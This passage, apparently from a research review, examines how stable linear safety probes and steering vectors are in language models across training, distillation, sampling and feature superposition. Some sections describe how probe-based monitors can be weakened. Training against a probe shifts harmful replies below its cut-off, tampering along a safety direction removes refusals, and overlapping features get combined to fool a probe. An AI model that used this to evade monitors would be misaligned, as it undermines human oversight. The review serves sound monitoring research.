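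Maruyama and Pace then applied the general direction from one checkpoint to the others. Directions from steps 1,000 and 10,000 worked throughout pretraining but did much worse after chat training. Directions from about step 80,000 onwards worked in both stages. The usual test exaggerates how much the model has learned. Even a nearly untrained model had an AUC of about 0.9 because the prompts contained telltale words, and rewording the prompts lowered it to between 0.6 and 0.8. But an independent check gave roughly the same timing. When the researchers added directions from different checkpoints to the finished model's activations, those from about step 100,000 onwards predictably changed how often it refused, while earlier ones tended to produce incoherent text or had no reliable effect. So a probe made late in pretraining may still work after chat training when an early one doesn't.

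*Fast and Accurate Probing of In-Training LLMs' Downstream Performances* (Liu, Lun and colleagues, 2026) also found that probes trained on earlier checkpoints work on later ones. These probes predict whether a model will solve a given problem in mathematics, coding or general knowledge. A probe trained at step 200,000 of the same Olmo model had an AUC of 0.764 at that step and 0.751 at the last pretraining checkpoint. In Apertus-8B, the AUC of a probe trained at step 400,000 fell from 0.781 at that step to 0.743 at step 2,627,000.

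This is limited evidence for linear safety probes because the probe that transferred was a small neural network reading all the layers. A linear probe averaged only 0.58 at the checkpoint where it was trained. The network may also have partly learned how hard each problem looks, which doesn't change when the model does. One of Liu and colleagues' tests fits this reading. When they added noise to the model's weights, its success rate fell from 50% to 29%, but the probe's average prediction fell only from 52% to 46%, and the probe still ranked the problems about as well as before.

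### Does safety have its own part of the weights?

If safety occupied its own set of directions in a model's weights, a developer could prevent further training from changing them and perhaps protect the probes as well. Ponkshe, Shah and colleagues tested whether such directions exist in five Llama and Qwen models with 1 to 7 billion parameters (*Safety Subspaces are Not Linearly Distinct*, 2025; published at ICLR 2026).

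They first subtracted a base model's weights from those of its aligned version, meaning the version trained to be helpful and harmless:

Δ = W(aligned) − W(base)

Singular value decomposition breaks each such matrix into directions ordered by how much of the change they account for. The top directions form the candidate safety subspace. Ponkshe and colleagues repeated the procedure with models trained only on safe answers. They then fine-tuned the models on either mathematics problems or harmful answers, and split each new weight change into the parts inside and outside the subspace.

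The harmful changes were no more concentrated in the subspace than the useful ones. Keeping only the part of each change inside the subspace improved the model's mathematics more than keeping an equally large random part, but it also made harmful training more effective. Any change to the weights along the leading directions appears to have a large effect on behaviour.

Removing the subspace's directions didn't isolate the harm either. When the training data was mostly mathematics with 20% harmful examples, removing the part of the change inside the subspace reduced both harmfulness and mathematical ability. Removing random directions instead reduced harmfulness about as fast, but mathematical ability more slowly.

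It was still possible that safety training and harmful training shared some other subspace. To check, Ponkshe and colleagues took the main directions of two weight changes, collected them in matrices Q₁ and Q₂ with k₁ and k₂ columns, and computed the overlap:

overlap = ‖Q₁ᵀQ₂‖² / min(k₁, k₂)

Here ‖·‖² is the sum of the squared entries. The result is 0 if the two sets of directions are at right angles and 1 if one contains the other. Of the three pairs, harmful and safety changes never overlapped the most, and sometimes overlapped the least.

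The paper reports a similar result for activations, where harmful and harmless prompts occupy overlapping regions. Probes can still work despite this overlap, because they need only a difference in means, and two classes can have different means even if they vary along exactly the same directions. But the overlap makes it less likely that a developer can protect a probe by shielding one part of the weights, because useful training changes the weights along the same directions.

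### When only the cut-off fails

Further training can also cause a threshold shift. *Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability* (2026) describes this in two models fine-tuned using the scores of an unchanged harmfulness probe. The average score fell for both harmful and harmless replies, until the harmful ones also lay on the harmless side of the threshold. Newly trained probes could still separate the two classes, with AUCs of 0.88 and 0.90, compared with 0.88 and 0.89 before the fine-tuning.

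That training acted directly on the probe's scores, but ordinary distillation seems to cause a milder shift. At their default cut-off, Tsatsos's probes flagged 29% to 42% of the harmless but alarming OR-Bench prompts on the base models and 38% to 68% on the distilled ones. The AUC on OR-Bench rose or fell by at most 0.042.

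## Is a concept with a wider gap between its classes more stable?

Of the four concepts Duan followed through model updates, personal information was the hardest to detect at the start and degraded the most. Its probe began with a d′ of about 1.5, compared with 2.3 to 3.5 for the other three.

If a wide gap generally protects a probe, a developer could tell before changing the model which probes will last. But four concepts are too few to establish that a wide gap is protective, and some of the updates targeted personal information directly. Tsatsos's results show no such pattern, since the probe with the lowest AUC on its base model kept the largest share of its separation after distillation.

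### Three measures of strength

A concept can be "strongly represented" in at least three senses. Separation, d′, is the distance between the class means divided by the spread along the line between them. The size of the mean difference is that distance alone. The share of variance explained compares the distance with the variation in every direction, not only along the line. Raju (2026), in *The Geometric Canary*, gives a general formula for this share, which for two equally large classes reduces to

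share = (G²/4) / (G²/4 + V)

where G is the distance between the class means and V is the sum of the within-class variances over all dimensions.

These measures can rank two concepts differently, as in this made-up example:

| | Concept A | Concept B |
|---|---|---|
| Distance between means, G | 6 | 4 |
| Spread along the concept direction | 3 | 1 |
| Total within-class variance, V | 36 | 96 |
| Separation, d′ | 2 | 4 |
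| AUC | 0.92 | 0.998 |
| Share of variance explained | 20% | 4% |

A is stronger by size and by share of variance, but B's probe makes far fewer mistakes. The texts used for B vary a lot, perhaps in length and topic, so B accounts for little of their total variance. But hardly any of that variation lies along B's direction, so it causes few probe errors.

The share of variance matters for another reason, which is that it determines how precisely a small sample fixes the direction. *On The Variability of Concept Activation Vectors* (2025) proves that random sampling of one class adds an error with total variance V/n to a difference of means, where n is the number of examples. With errors from both classes, two estimates from separate samples have an expected cosine of about

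nG² / (nG² + 2V)

This is Varshney's formula for split-half agreement, written in different units. With eight examples per class, it gives an agreement of 0.80 for A and 0.40 for B, even though B has twice the separation.

Real concepts behave much like B. For *From Stories to Features*, Scherbakov, Chernikov and colleagues (2026) had language models write two million short stories illustrating 1,036 pairs of opposites, such as honesty and deception, and computed a difference of means for each pair. With eight stories on each side, the directions already classified new stories well, with a median AUC of 0.81 to 0.93 depending on the model, but they had not settled. Two directions from separate sets of eight stories had a cosine of only 0.39 to 0.47. With 128 stories, the AUC rose to between 0.985 and 0.997 and the cosine to between 0.91 and 0.93. The formula, fitted to the cosines at eight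 stories, predicts exactly that cosine range at 128, so sampling error alone can explain the disagreement at eight.

### How much noise can a wide gap absorb?

Suppose noise doubles the variance of the scores along the probe's direction. The spread grows by a factor of √2, so d′ falls by the same factor, or 29%, for every concept. The effect on accuracy depends on the concept's original d′. The last column assumes that the developer resets the cut-off after the change to keep false positives at 5%.

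| Original d′ | New d′ | AUC | Positive examples caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.41 | 0.92 → 0.84 | 64% → 41% |
| 4 | 2.83 | 0.998 → 0.98 | 99% → 88% |

The second concept's probe now misses 12% of the positive examples instead of 1%, even though its AUC barely changes. A developer relying on the probe as a monitor would notice the extra misses.

This calculation favours the concept with the larger d′ because it assumes that the noise grows with the concept's own spread, but rounding errors and other disturbances may not. If noise with a variance of 9 is added to both concepts in the earlier example, A's spread rises from 3 to 4.2 and B's from 1 to 3.2. A's d′ falls from 2 to 1.41 and B's from 4 to 1.26, so A now has the better probe. When a disturbance is large and its size is fixed, the distance between the means matters more than the original d′. In this example, A overtakes B once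 the noise variance exceeds 5.4.

Neither measure offers much protection when the texts change. The honesty direction that was almost perfect on the original TruthfulQA questions did little better than chance on paraphrases. Separation is measured between two particular sets of texts, and some of the gap may come from correlates that new texts lack. A wide gap helps a probe tolerate noise and moderate rotation, but it doesn't show that the probe has found the right concept.

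### Do well-separated behaviours respond better to steering?

Most research on representation strength concerns steering rather than probing. In *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, Braun (2025) tried to explain why steering works for some behaviours and not others. The study covers 36 behaviours in Llama-2-7B-Chat, including power-seeking, resistance to shutdown, religious belief and interest in music. Each test question has two answers, one of which matches the behaviour. For example, one question about short-sightedness offers 10 dollars now or 100 dollars after a week.

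Braun ran 250 questions per behaviour through the model twice, once with each answer attached, and recorded the activations at the answer token in layer 13. Subtracting the two gives one difference per question. The average of these differences is the steering vector, which is the same as the difference of means. Braun then added the vector to the model's activations on 500 new questions and measured the change in

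m = logit(matching answer) − logit(other answer)

where a logit is the model's raw score for a token. A rise in m means that steering worked on that question, and a fall means that it pushed the model the wrong way.

Steering had larger average effects and backfired on fewer questions for behaviours whose training activations had higher directional agreement (the average cosine between the individual activation differences and the steering vector) or higher d′ along that vector. Both correlations were statistically significant.

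Steering backfired on 3% of the questions for the most reliable behaviour and on 50% for the least reliable. It backfired on between 9.5% and 22.5% of the questions for the six most steerable behaviours, and on about half for the six least steerable. For those last six, some ways of building the vector gave a negative average effect.

The more the individual differences vary in direction, the more they cancel when averaged, and the shorter the resulting steering vector is relative to a typical difference. For the most steerable behaviours, a typical difference was about twice as long as the steering vector. For the least steerable, it was more than four times as long. If all the differences for a behaviour had the same length, their average cosine with the steering vector would be about 0.5 for the most steerable behaviours and below 0.25 for the least. So even for the most steerable behaviours,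 a typical question's difference lies about 60° from the steering vector.

Braun also reports that two other linear methods, logistic regression and linear discriminant analysis (which finds the Fisher direction), separated the classes with little or no overlap even for behaviours that were hard to steer. That doesn't show much, because Braun fitted and tested them on the same 1,000 activations. In a space of 4,096 dimensions, a linear boundary can almost always separate 1,000 points perfectly, even if their labels are random.

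### A stable direction that doesn't steer

Braun's most relevant test for probes measured how consistently small samples of questions reproduced each direction. The cosines averaged 0.89 for the six most steerable behaviours and 0.50 for the six least steerable, so more steerable behaviours usually had more stable directions. There were clear exceptions, such as the behaviour ranked 32nd of 36 for steerability, whose cosine of 0.90 was as high as that of the behaviour ranked first.

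The prompt format mattered even more. In one variant, Braun replaced the attached answers with instructions to show or avoid the behaviour. Directions from different samples then had cosines of at least 0.96 for all 36 behaviours, but steering was no more reliable overall. Directions for the same behaviour could still differ greatly between formats, with cosines from 0.07 to 0.86.

Scherbakov and colleagues found much less dependence on format. In Qwen3-8B, the directions from different presentations of the same stories had average cosine similarities above 0.9. One likely reason is that they averaged activations over nearly all of a story's tokens, whereas Braun used the activation at a single token, which depends heavily on what the model is about to write.

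### Does the result hold across models and layers?

Braun's study covers one model and one layer. *Signatures of Steerability in Activation Space of Language Models* (Bhattarai and Alhanai, 2026) extends the question to every layer of six newer models from the Qwen, Gemma and Llama families, with 3 to 14 billion parameters. It uses 38 datasets: 26 on personality and attitudes, five on truthfulness and seven on safety. The safety questions contrast a safe answer with an unsafe one on subjects such as illegal activities, privacy and physical health.

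Their main measure of strength is a signal-to-noise ratio:

SNR = G² / (V⁺ + V⁻)

where V⁺ and V⁻ are the total variances within the two classes. For equally large classes, the share of variance explained equals SNR/(SNR + 2), so the two measures always rank concepts in the same order. Steerability is the slope of the average m against the strength of steering.

The correlation between SNR and steerability was 0.69 to 0.82, depending on the model, and 0.77 to 0.90 on the safety datasets alone. It was 0.74 when Bhattarai and Alhanai controlled for differences between datasets, and the same when they instead controlled for differences between layers, so the fact that some datasets or layers are easier than others doesn't fully explain the relationship. The rank correlation was weaker when they controlled for datasets (0.56), so SNR is a less dependable guide to the best layer for a given concept.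 In most comparisons, directional agreement correlated with steerability nearly as strongly as SNR did.

On the personality datasets, they also tested the size of the mean difference by itself, using G²:

| Model | Correlation of G² with steerability | Correlation of SNR with steerability |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B | 0.64 | 0.81 |
| Qwen3-4B | 0.67 | 0.58 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 0.72 | 0.80 |
| Gemma-3-4B | 0.60 | 0.76 |
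| Llama-3.1-8B | −0.03 | 0.70 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 0.12 | 0.65 |

The size of the gap alone is a poor predictor of stability in the Llama models. This may be partly because activations tend to grow from layer to layer, so a large gap in a late layer can be small relative to the activations there. The two models' rank correlations for size were higher, at 0.49 and 0.44, which suggests that a few extreme values distort the figures in the table.

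Some of the link between a wider gap and stronger steering comes from the method. Both studies add the steering vector at its natural length, so a behaviour with a small mean difference gets a shorter vector. That would produce a correlation with the size of the effect even if every direction were equally good. It doesn't as easily explain Braun's result for questions on which steering backfired, since a shorter vector in the same direction should usually have a smaller effect rather than the opposite one.

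To find out why SNR predicts how well steering works, Bhattarai and Alhanai built artificial activations in which they knew the concept's true direction. SNR had a rank correlation of 0.91 with the cosine between the estimated direction and the true one. The sampling formula largely predicts this correlation, since a higher SNR means a more accurate estimate for a fixed number of examples. The result supports the idea that steering often fails because the researcher has a bad estimate of the direction, but it doesn't show that the direction will stay the same when the model changes.

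### From steering to probes

A probe can work where steering fails, even in the same model, because a probe only has to read an activation, whereas a steering vector has to change something that later layers use. *Read-Best Is Not Steer-Best* (2026) reports that in multimodal models, probes work best at layers where the representation is fully separable, while steering works best earlier, before the output is determined. In the medical setting of *Decodable but Not Corrected by Fixed Residual-Stream Linear Steering* (2026), a probe's confidence on a case had almost no correlation (−0.002) with the effect of steering on it. *Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed* (2026) describes five kinds of factual concept that nonlinear probes could detect in a middle layer of Gemma-2-2B, but on which steering had no effect.

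Raju comes closer to testing probes, using 35 to 69 models that turn a text into a single vector. Class separation had a rank correlation of 0.89 to 0.95 with "steerability", which Raju measured by pushing the vectors along a probe's own direction and recording the largest fall in the probe's accuracy. A big enough push puts every example on the same side of the boundary and reduces accuracy to chance. The fall therefore mostly measures how accurate the probe was before the push, so a strong correlation with separation is unsurprising. If anything, a large fall suggests that the probe is vulnerable.

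A direct test would measure d′ for many concepts, then compress or retrain the model and check which of the old probes kept most of their separation. The public stories from Scherbakov and colleagues would make this fairly easy to do for about a thousand concepts. Until someone does it, Duan's four concepts are more direct evidence than any of the steering correlations.

### Can a safety concept be too linear?

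A strong linear representation may also make a model easier to attack. *The Blessing and Curse of Dimensionality in Safety Alignment* (Teo, Nguyen and Abdullaev, 2025) argues that if a model's safety depends heavily on one direction, anyone who can edit its activations can easily target that direction. It also argues that the problem grows with the number of dimensions in the activations, because abstract concepts form clear linear structures only when there are enough dimensions.

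Teo and colleagues have only indirect evidence for the second claim. They used emotion as a stand-in for safety and found that probes for positive and negative emotion were clearly more accurate in models with more than about 2,000 dimensions. But those models also had more parameters and different training, so the number of dimensions may not be the cause.

The evidence on tampering is stronger. In three chat models with about 7 billion parameters, tampering along the safety direction removed more than half of the refusals of harmful requests, and nearly all in two of the models. Teo and colleagues then compressed part of each model's computation into fewer dimensions and fine-tuned the model to refuse harmful requests. One version of this defence restored most refusals in all three models, and another did so in two but helped little in Qwen2. Fine-tuning without the compression was much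 less effective, so the compression contributed.

One version of the defence left the model unable to do many tasks unlike its fine-tuning data, including school mathematics. Under attack, the defended models still refused between 30% and 76% of harmless requests. In Llama-2, both versions also blurred the visible separation between safe and unsafe prompts. That may help the model resist this kind of tampering, but it could weaken a linear probe that relies on the same separation.

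## Do more examples make a concept more stable?

A concept can have a wide gap between its classes and still have a badly estimated direction if there are too few examples to locate the gap. "More examples" can mean more passages involving the concept in the model's training data, which may change what the model represents. It can also mean more labelled texts for fitting the probe, which improve the researcher's estimate of the direction without changing the model.

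### Counting facts in the training data

The clearest evidence on training data concerns facts rather than safety concepts. In *On Linear Representations and Pretraining Data Frequency in Language Models*, Merullo, Smith and colleagues (2025) tested whether language models linearly represent 25 factual relations, such as a country's capital or a person's mother. They excluded one relation because 74% of its answers were "Antarctica". For the others, they counted how often the subject and object of each fact appeared in the same stretch of training text. For the OLMo models, they searched about 2 trillion tokens for some 10,000 terms.

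"Linear" has a different meaning here than it does for a probe. Let s be the activation of the subject ("Miles Davis") at a middle layer, and o the final activation from which the model predicts the object ("trumpet"). Many nonlinear layers lie between the two. A relation counts as linear if a single map

o ≈ Ws + b

can stand in for those layers whatever the subject. Merullo and colleagues estimated W and b from eight examples per relation, by measuring how o responds to small changes in s and averaging the results. They then used the map to edit the subject's activation so that the model would give a different answer, such as "guitar" for Miles Davis. Their main measure, causality, is the share of these edits that worked.

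Causality correlated more strongly with the average number of times that subject and object occurred together (0.82) than with the frequency of the subject alone (0.66) or the object alone (0.59). Average causality exceeded 0.9 for relations whose pairs had occurred together at least about 1,000 times in OLMo-7B, 2,000 times in GPT-J (6 billion parameters) and 4,000 times in OLMo-1B. The stage of training made little difference in the OLMo models, where a relation that had passed the threshold after the first 41 billion tokens was very likely to be linear already. Larger models may need fewer examples, but three models are too few to establish that.

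The thresholds aren't strict requirements, since some rarer relations were linear too. A model also doesn't need a linear map to answer correctly. A star and its constellation occurred together only about 21 times on average. With five examples in the prompt, OLMo-7B still named the right constellation 84% of the time, but only 44% of the edits worked.

Merullo and colleagues don't claim that frequency causes linearity, because testing that would require retraining models on altered data. Relations that appear often in text may also differ in other ways, such as being simpler.

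### Why the thresholds don't apply to safety concepts

A researcher can count how often "France" appears near "Paris", but harmfulness and deception have no such word pairs. A request for help with a poisoning rarely contains the word "harmful", and most texts containing the word "deception" aren't deceptive. Some ordinary knowledge is also hard to count. When Merullo and colleagues tried eight commonsense relations, the correlation fell to 0.42. One of their examples links "researching history" to "historian", but a model can learn what historians do from many passages that don't contain both terms.

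Concepts without countable pairs can still become linear, at least in theory. *I Predict Therefore I Am* (Liu, Gong and colleagues, 2025) treats concepts as hidden variables that generate the text, and proves that under certain conditions, a model trained to predict the next token represents the log-probabilities of those concepts approximately linearly. The proof assumes that the model has had enough data to learn the true probabilities, so it doesn't estimate how much data a concept needs.

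The factual study also didn't test whether an old linear map still worked on a later checkpoint. The researchers fitted a new map at every checkpoint, which shows whether a map had formed but not whether it would last. A direction can form early and still fail later, as Maruyama and Pace's harmfulness directions did after chat training.

A safety concept's linearity may be only a rough guide to its training support, judging by results for facts. Merullo and colleagues used a model fitted on OLMo to predict term counts in GPT-J's training data from how linearly GPT-J represented facts. It estimated the frequency of objects to within a factor of ten 65% of the time, compared with 31% for guessing the average. For subject-object pairs, whose frequency is most closely related to linearity, its predictions were hardly better than guessing the average in most comparisons. Some estimates were far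 off, and the one for the constellation Boötes was 346 times too high. The estimate for "Princess Diana" was 5,826 with Prince William as the subject and 131 with Prince Harry, while the true count was 27,094.

### Frequent features explain more variance

An earlier experiment with small networks shows how frequency might affect the strength of a representation. Lampinen, Chan and Hermann (2024), in *Learned feature representations are biased by complexity, learning order, position, and more*, trained networks to output four features of a list of binary inputs. Two were easy and only required copying one input, while the other two were hard and required computing whether the sum of four inputs was odd. One easy feature and one hard feature were each present in 50% of the examples, and the other two were each present in 10%.

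The networks learned all four features perfectly, but the rare ones explained less of the variance in the activations than equally difficult common ones. Lampinen and colleagues suggest that common features get more updates and so are learned earlier. In a related experiment, teaching the hard feature first narrowed its disadvantage, so the order of learning matters.

However, part of the effect of rarity follows from how variance is calculated. A feature that is present in a share p of the examples and shifts activations by a distance G contributes p(1 − p)G² to the variance. That is 0.25G² for a feature present in half the examples and 0.09G² for one present in 10%. Because the test data had the same proportions as the training data, the rarer feature would explain 64% less variance even if it shifted activations by the same distance.

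A feature that explains little variance may be easier to disturb. In a network with one easy and one hard feature, much smaller changes to the activations could reverse the answer for the hard one. Lampinen and colleagues mention robustness as a possible consequence, but they didn't run this test on rare and common features. Frequency may also affect stability separately, by changing how much a feature overlaps with others.

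### How many labelled examples does a probe need?

The effect of labelled examples is easier to calculate. Suppose we compute a difference of means from n examples per class, the true class means are Δ apart in units of the spread within a class, and activations vary by that same spread in each of k dimensions. The average of n examples then has an error with variance 1/n in each dimension, or k/n in total. The variances of the two averages add when we subtract one from the other, so the difference of means has a total error variance of 2k/n.

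When k is large, nearly all of this error is at right angles to the true direction. The estimate then has a length of Δ along the true direction and about √(2k/n) across it, so by Pythagoras

cos² ≈ Δ² / (Δ² + 2k/n)

where cos is the cosine between the estimated direction and the true one. The earlier formula for sampling error compared two estimates with each other. Both contain errors, so their cosine is lower, at about the square of this one.

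The following figures assume k = 100. They are an idealised calculation, not measurements.

| Δ | Examples per class | Cosine with true direction | d′ on the fitting texts | d′ on new texts | AUC on new texts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 16 | 0.75 | 5.3 | 3.0 | 0.98 |
| 4 | 160 | 0.96 | 4.2 | 3.9 | 0.997 |
| 2 | 16 | 0.49 | 4.1 | 1.0 | 0.76 |
| 2 | 160 | 0.87 | 2.3 | 1.7 | 0.89 |

With 16 examples per class, the weaker concept has a d′ of 4.1 on the texts used to fit it but only 1.0 on new texts. The higher value is almost the same as the stronger concept's d′ on its own fitting texts with 160 examples per class. A small fitting set can therefore make a weak concept look strong. It can also produce wide confidence intervals, like those Messenger found with 16 pairs of prompts.

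Strength and support can also make up for each other, because the cosine depends only on nΔ²/k. A concept with half the separation needs four times as many examples to reach the same cosine. For a cosine of 0.95, the stronger concept in the table needs about 116 examples per class and the weaker one about 463.

Real activations vary more in some dimensions than in others. The formula for the cosine still holds if Δ is the separation d′ and k is the total within-class variance divided by the variance along the concept direction. The last two columns of the table are less general because they assume that the variance within each class is equal in every dimension.

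### When one class is easy to collect

Researchers can often find thousands of harmless texts but only a few dozen good examples of a concept such as deception. With unequal class sizes, the total error is k/n⁺ + k/n⁻, and adding harmless texts reduces only the second term. If Δ is 4 and each class has 16 examples, the cosine is 0.75. An unlimited number of harmless texts would raise it to 0.85, as would just 16 more examples of each class.

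*On The Variability of Concept Activation Vectors* tested how the number of random examples affects the variability of concept activation vectors. A concept activation vector is the direction that a linear classifier finds between examples of a concept and randomly chosen ones. The study held the concept examples fixed, varied the number of random examples N from 10 to 300, and computed 50 vectors at each N for images, tables, film reviews, and images paired with text. It measured variability by summing the variance of each coordinate across the 50 vectors.

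Variability fell roughly as 1/N, as sampling theory predicts, but the fit was better for some methods than others. The study fitted curves of the form a/N + b, where b is variability that doesn't shrink. These are the results for one layer of a language model that classifies film reviews, with the last column calculated from the fitted curves:

| Method | Fitted variability | Reduction from 30 to 300 random examples |
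|---|---|---|
| Difference of means | 2.42/N | 90% |
| Logistic regression | 4.02/N + 0.121 | 47% |
| Support vector machine | 2.69/N + 0.215 | 26% |

The fitted classifiers may still settle with more examples, despite the constants. The proofs for logistic regression and the support vector machine describe what happens as N becomes very large, and 300 examples may not be enough. In the experiments on tables, even difference of means had a constant of up to 0.21.

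Low variability in this test also doesn't mean the vector is right. The concept examples stay the same, so the vectors converge on the direction defined by those examples, including their peculiarities. A separate test varied the number of concept examples instead, and the directions became more stable as that number grew. According to the study, though, a larger set can still illustrate the concept poorly.

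Yes-or-no results can still vary after a direction has become stable. The study also measured how often a small step along the vector raised an image classifier's score for a given class, such as "zebra". In many settings, this proportion kept varying from run to run after the vector had settled, because some images were so close to the boundary between a rise and a fall that a tiny change in the vector reversed the result. Averaging the results of several runs helped more than adding random examples to a single run. A probe's classifications are similarly unstable for texts that score close to its cut-off.

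### What happens when a fifth of the examples are removed?

In *RAPTOR*, Gao, Zhu and colleagues (2026) tested stability on larger language models. Their method, also called RAPTOR, is logistic regression with a penalty chosen separately for each model, layer and concept. They removed a random 20% of the labelled texts, refitted the direction, repeated this 20 times, and averaged the cosines between all pairs of directions. The tests covered every layer of three models and six datasets, including hate speech, sarcasm and true or false statements.

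The accuracy figures below come from six models, including those three:

| Method | Typical cosine between refits | Accuracy at the best layer |
|---|---|---|
| Difference of means | 0.99 | 82.7% |
| GCS (averages over many directions) | 0.95 | 84.9% |
| RAPTOR | 0.90 | 86.6% |
| Logistic regression with a fixed penalty | 0.81 | 83.6% |
| xRFM (a nonlinear method) | 0.70 | 86.4% |

The most stable direction gave the least accurate classifier. Some of the classifier's errors may come from the cut-off, which Gao and colleagues put halfway between the class means without adjusting. In logistic regression, choosing the penalty well improved both accuracy and stability, so a researcher can gain some stability without collecting more data. The penalty usually determined which direction logistic regression picked, because a linear boundary could separate the training data perfectly in 152 of the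 168 combinations of layer and dataset they checked.

These cosines make the directions look better supported than they are, because any two refits share about 80% of their examples. For difference of means, the effect is easy to calculate. Let G be the true distance between the class means and E the total sampling error in the full dataset. Each refit uses 80% of the data, so its error is E/0.8 = 1.25E, and a portion E of that is common to all the refits. The expected cosine is therefore about

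(G² + E) / (G² + 1.25E)

If the concept had no effect on the activations, G would be 0 and the cosine would still be 0.80. A cosine of 0.99 corresponds to about 0.96 between directions from two completely separate datasets of the original size. The lowest result for difference of means, 0.93 on CounterFact, a dataset of true and false facts, corresponds to only about 0.70. These conversions are rough because the reported cosines are averages over layers. They also don't apply to the other methods, which don't give every example equal weight.

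The ranking also calls for caution because of how Gao and colleagues compared the directions. They compared most of them on raw activations, which made cosines unreliable in Tsatsos's tests. They compared the xRFM directions on rescaled activations, so xRFM's 0.70 isn't on the same scale as the other values.

They also derive a similar formula for logistic regression. In their idealised model, the cosine between two independently fitted probes is the squared length of the weight vector's component along the true direction, divided by the squared length of the full weight vector. The accuracy of these probes depends on the number of examples per dimension, n/p, rather than on n alone.

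Gao and colleagues tested this on real activations by varying the number of training examples, n, in 12 combinations of model, dataset and layer. Their predictions ranked the resulting accuracies well, with a median rank correlation of 0.86. But p stayed the same within each combination, so doubling n also doubled n/p, and the experiment can't show which one matters. The correlation also somewhat overstates how well the predictions did, because they reported the penalty that gave the best match in each case.

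### Why near-copies help less than varied examples

All these calculations assume that the examples are independent. Many safety datasets break this assumption because they consist of a few templates filled in with different names, places or substances. Ten requests that differ only in the name of a poison produce very similar activations, so averaging them does little to cancel the template's peculiarities.

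Survey statisticians have a standard correction for this. If n examples come in groups of r, and examples in the same group have a correlation of c, their average is only as precise as that of

n / (1 + (r − 1)c)

independent examples. Take 160 prompts per class, written as ten variations on each of 16 templates, with a correlation of 0.8 within each template. They are worth about 160/8.2, or 20, independent prompts. For the stronger concept in the earlier table, the cosine with the true direction is then 0.78, compared with 0.96 for 160 unrelated prompts. Writing thousands more variations on the same templates would hardly raise it, because the number of effective examples can never exceed 16/0.8 = 20.

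Similarity between the two classes has the opposite effect. If each harmful prompt has a harmless counterpart with nearly the same wording, subtracting one class mean from the other cancels the features they share. With a correlation of 0.75 within each pair, the squared error is a quarter of that for unrelated prompts. In the idealised example with a Δ of 4, 16 such pairs give a cosine of 0.91 instead of 0.75. The pairs still need to differ from one another, because if the same change of wording separates every pair, the direction may capture only that change.

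Near-copies can also inflate a probe's accuracy when they are split between the training and test sets. Gao and colleagues checked for this in CounterFact by putting all statements about the same subject in the same set. This didn't lower RAPTOR's average accuracy at the best layer, which was 85.8% with the statements grouped and 84.3% without. But its advantage over xRFM shrank from 1.94 percentage points to 0.01, so repetition in a dataset can change which method seems best.

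Removing random texts, as in the RAPTOR stability test, wouldn't reveal that a dataset has too few templates. If each template has ten variations, removing 20% of the texts almost always leaves several variations of each template, so the refitted directions agree closely. Removing whole templates or topics at a time would be more informative, because it shows how much the direction depends on the particular ones in the dataset.

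## What happens when a concept overlaps other features in the model?

Collecting more varied examples helps a researcher locate a concept's direction, but it doesn't stop other features from affecting the score. If another feature's direction isn't at right angles to the concept's, the score changes whenever that feature is present. Some of this interference is unavoidable, because a space has only as many directions at right angles to one another as it has dimensions, and language models need many more. *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition* (Stevinson, Prieto et al., 2026) gives the example of Llama-3-8B, which has 4,096 dimensions at its output and over 128,000 tokens to choose from.

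Superposition means that a model stores more features than it has dimensions. Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) explain in *Toy Models of Superposition* that this can work because the number of directions almost at right angles to each other grows exponentially with the number of dimensions, and because most features are absent from most texts, so few of them interfere at once. According to *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store* (2026), capacity still grows exponentially with the number of dimensions even if later layers have to read each feature linearly.

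The number of features that can be active together is much smaller. In the survey *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, Shi, Li and colleagues (2026) report that a single linear map needs roughly k² dimensions to recover every possible combination of k active features. Ignoring constants and logarithms, 4,096 dimensions would be enough for about 64 active features. A probe's task is easier because it reads only one feature and can tolerate some error.

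### Adding up small overlaps

Suppose every feature's direction has length 1, and aᵢ is the strength of feature i in a text. The score along the direction of concept c is then

score = a_c + Σ aᵢ cos θᵢ

where θᵢ is the angle between feature i and the concept, and the sum runs over all the other features.

If 50 other features are each active at strength 1 and have a cosine of 0.1 or −0.1 to the concept, their combined effect on the concept's score depends on the signs. If the signs are random, most of the contributions cancel, and the typical shift is 0.1 × √50, or about 0.7. If all the signs agree, the shift is 0.1 × 50 = 5. A concept that adds 1 to its own score is still detectable when the signs are random. If the signs also vary from text to text and there is no other noise, its d′ is 1/0.7, or about 1.4, which gives an AUC of 0.84. A shift of 5 in the wrong texts would outweigh the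 concept's contribution. But if the same 50 features were active at the same strength in every text, they would shift every score equally, and moving the threshold by that amount would correct for it.

A cosine of 0.1 is high for unrelated features. Two random directions in 4,096 dimensions typically have a cosine of about 1/√4096, or 0.016, which would reduce the two shifts to 0.1 and 0.8. Serious interference is therefore more likely to come from features related to the concept, or from an attacker who chooses features whose effects add up.

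A probe can also be trained to avoid interference. If the 50 directions are at right angles to one another, they account for 50 × 0.1², or half, of the squared length of the concept's direction. A probe at right angles to all 50 is unaffected by them and still picks up √0.5, or 71%, of the concept's signal. This works only for features that vary in the probe's training data, and no probe can avoid every feature once their directions fill the whole space. The training data can also introduce overlap. Bhattarai and Alhanai note that a direction estimated from contrasting texts may include other features that happen to accompany the concept.

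### Testing interference in toy models

In a real network, nobody knows the full list of features. Elhage and colleagues therefore built small networks with features of their own choosing. Each network compresses a list of feature values x into fewer dimensions and then tries to restore it:

h = Wx, x′ = ReLU(Wᵀh + b)

Each column of W is one feature's direction, and ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. With five features and two dimensions, the network represented only the two most important features when all five were usually present. When each feature was absent from 90% of the inputs, the network represented all five, arranged as a pentagon. In a regular pentagon, neighbouring directions have a cosine of 0.31 and non-neighbouring directions have a cosine of −0.81. The ReLU removes the negative interference, and a slightly negative bias b removes some of the positive interference.

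This filtering works for ordinary inputs, but an attacker can slightly activate many overlapping features so that their combined effect gets past it. Elhage and colleagues measured how much damage an attack could do if it changed the input by at most 10% of the average input's length. Vulnerability more than tripled as superposition formed and closely followed the number of features per dimension.

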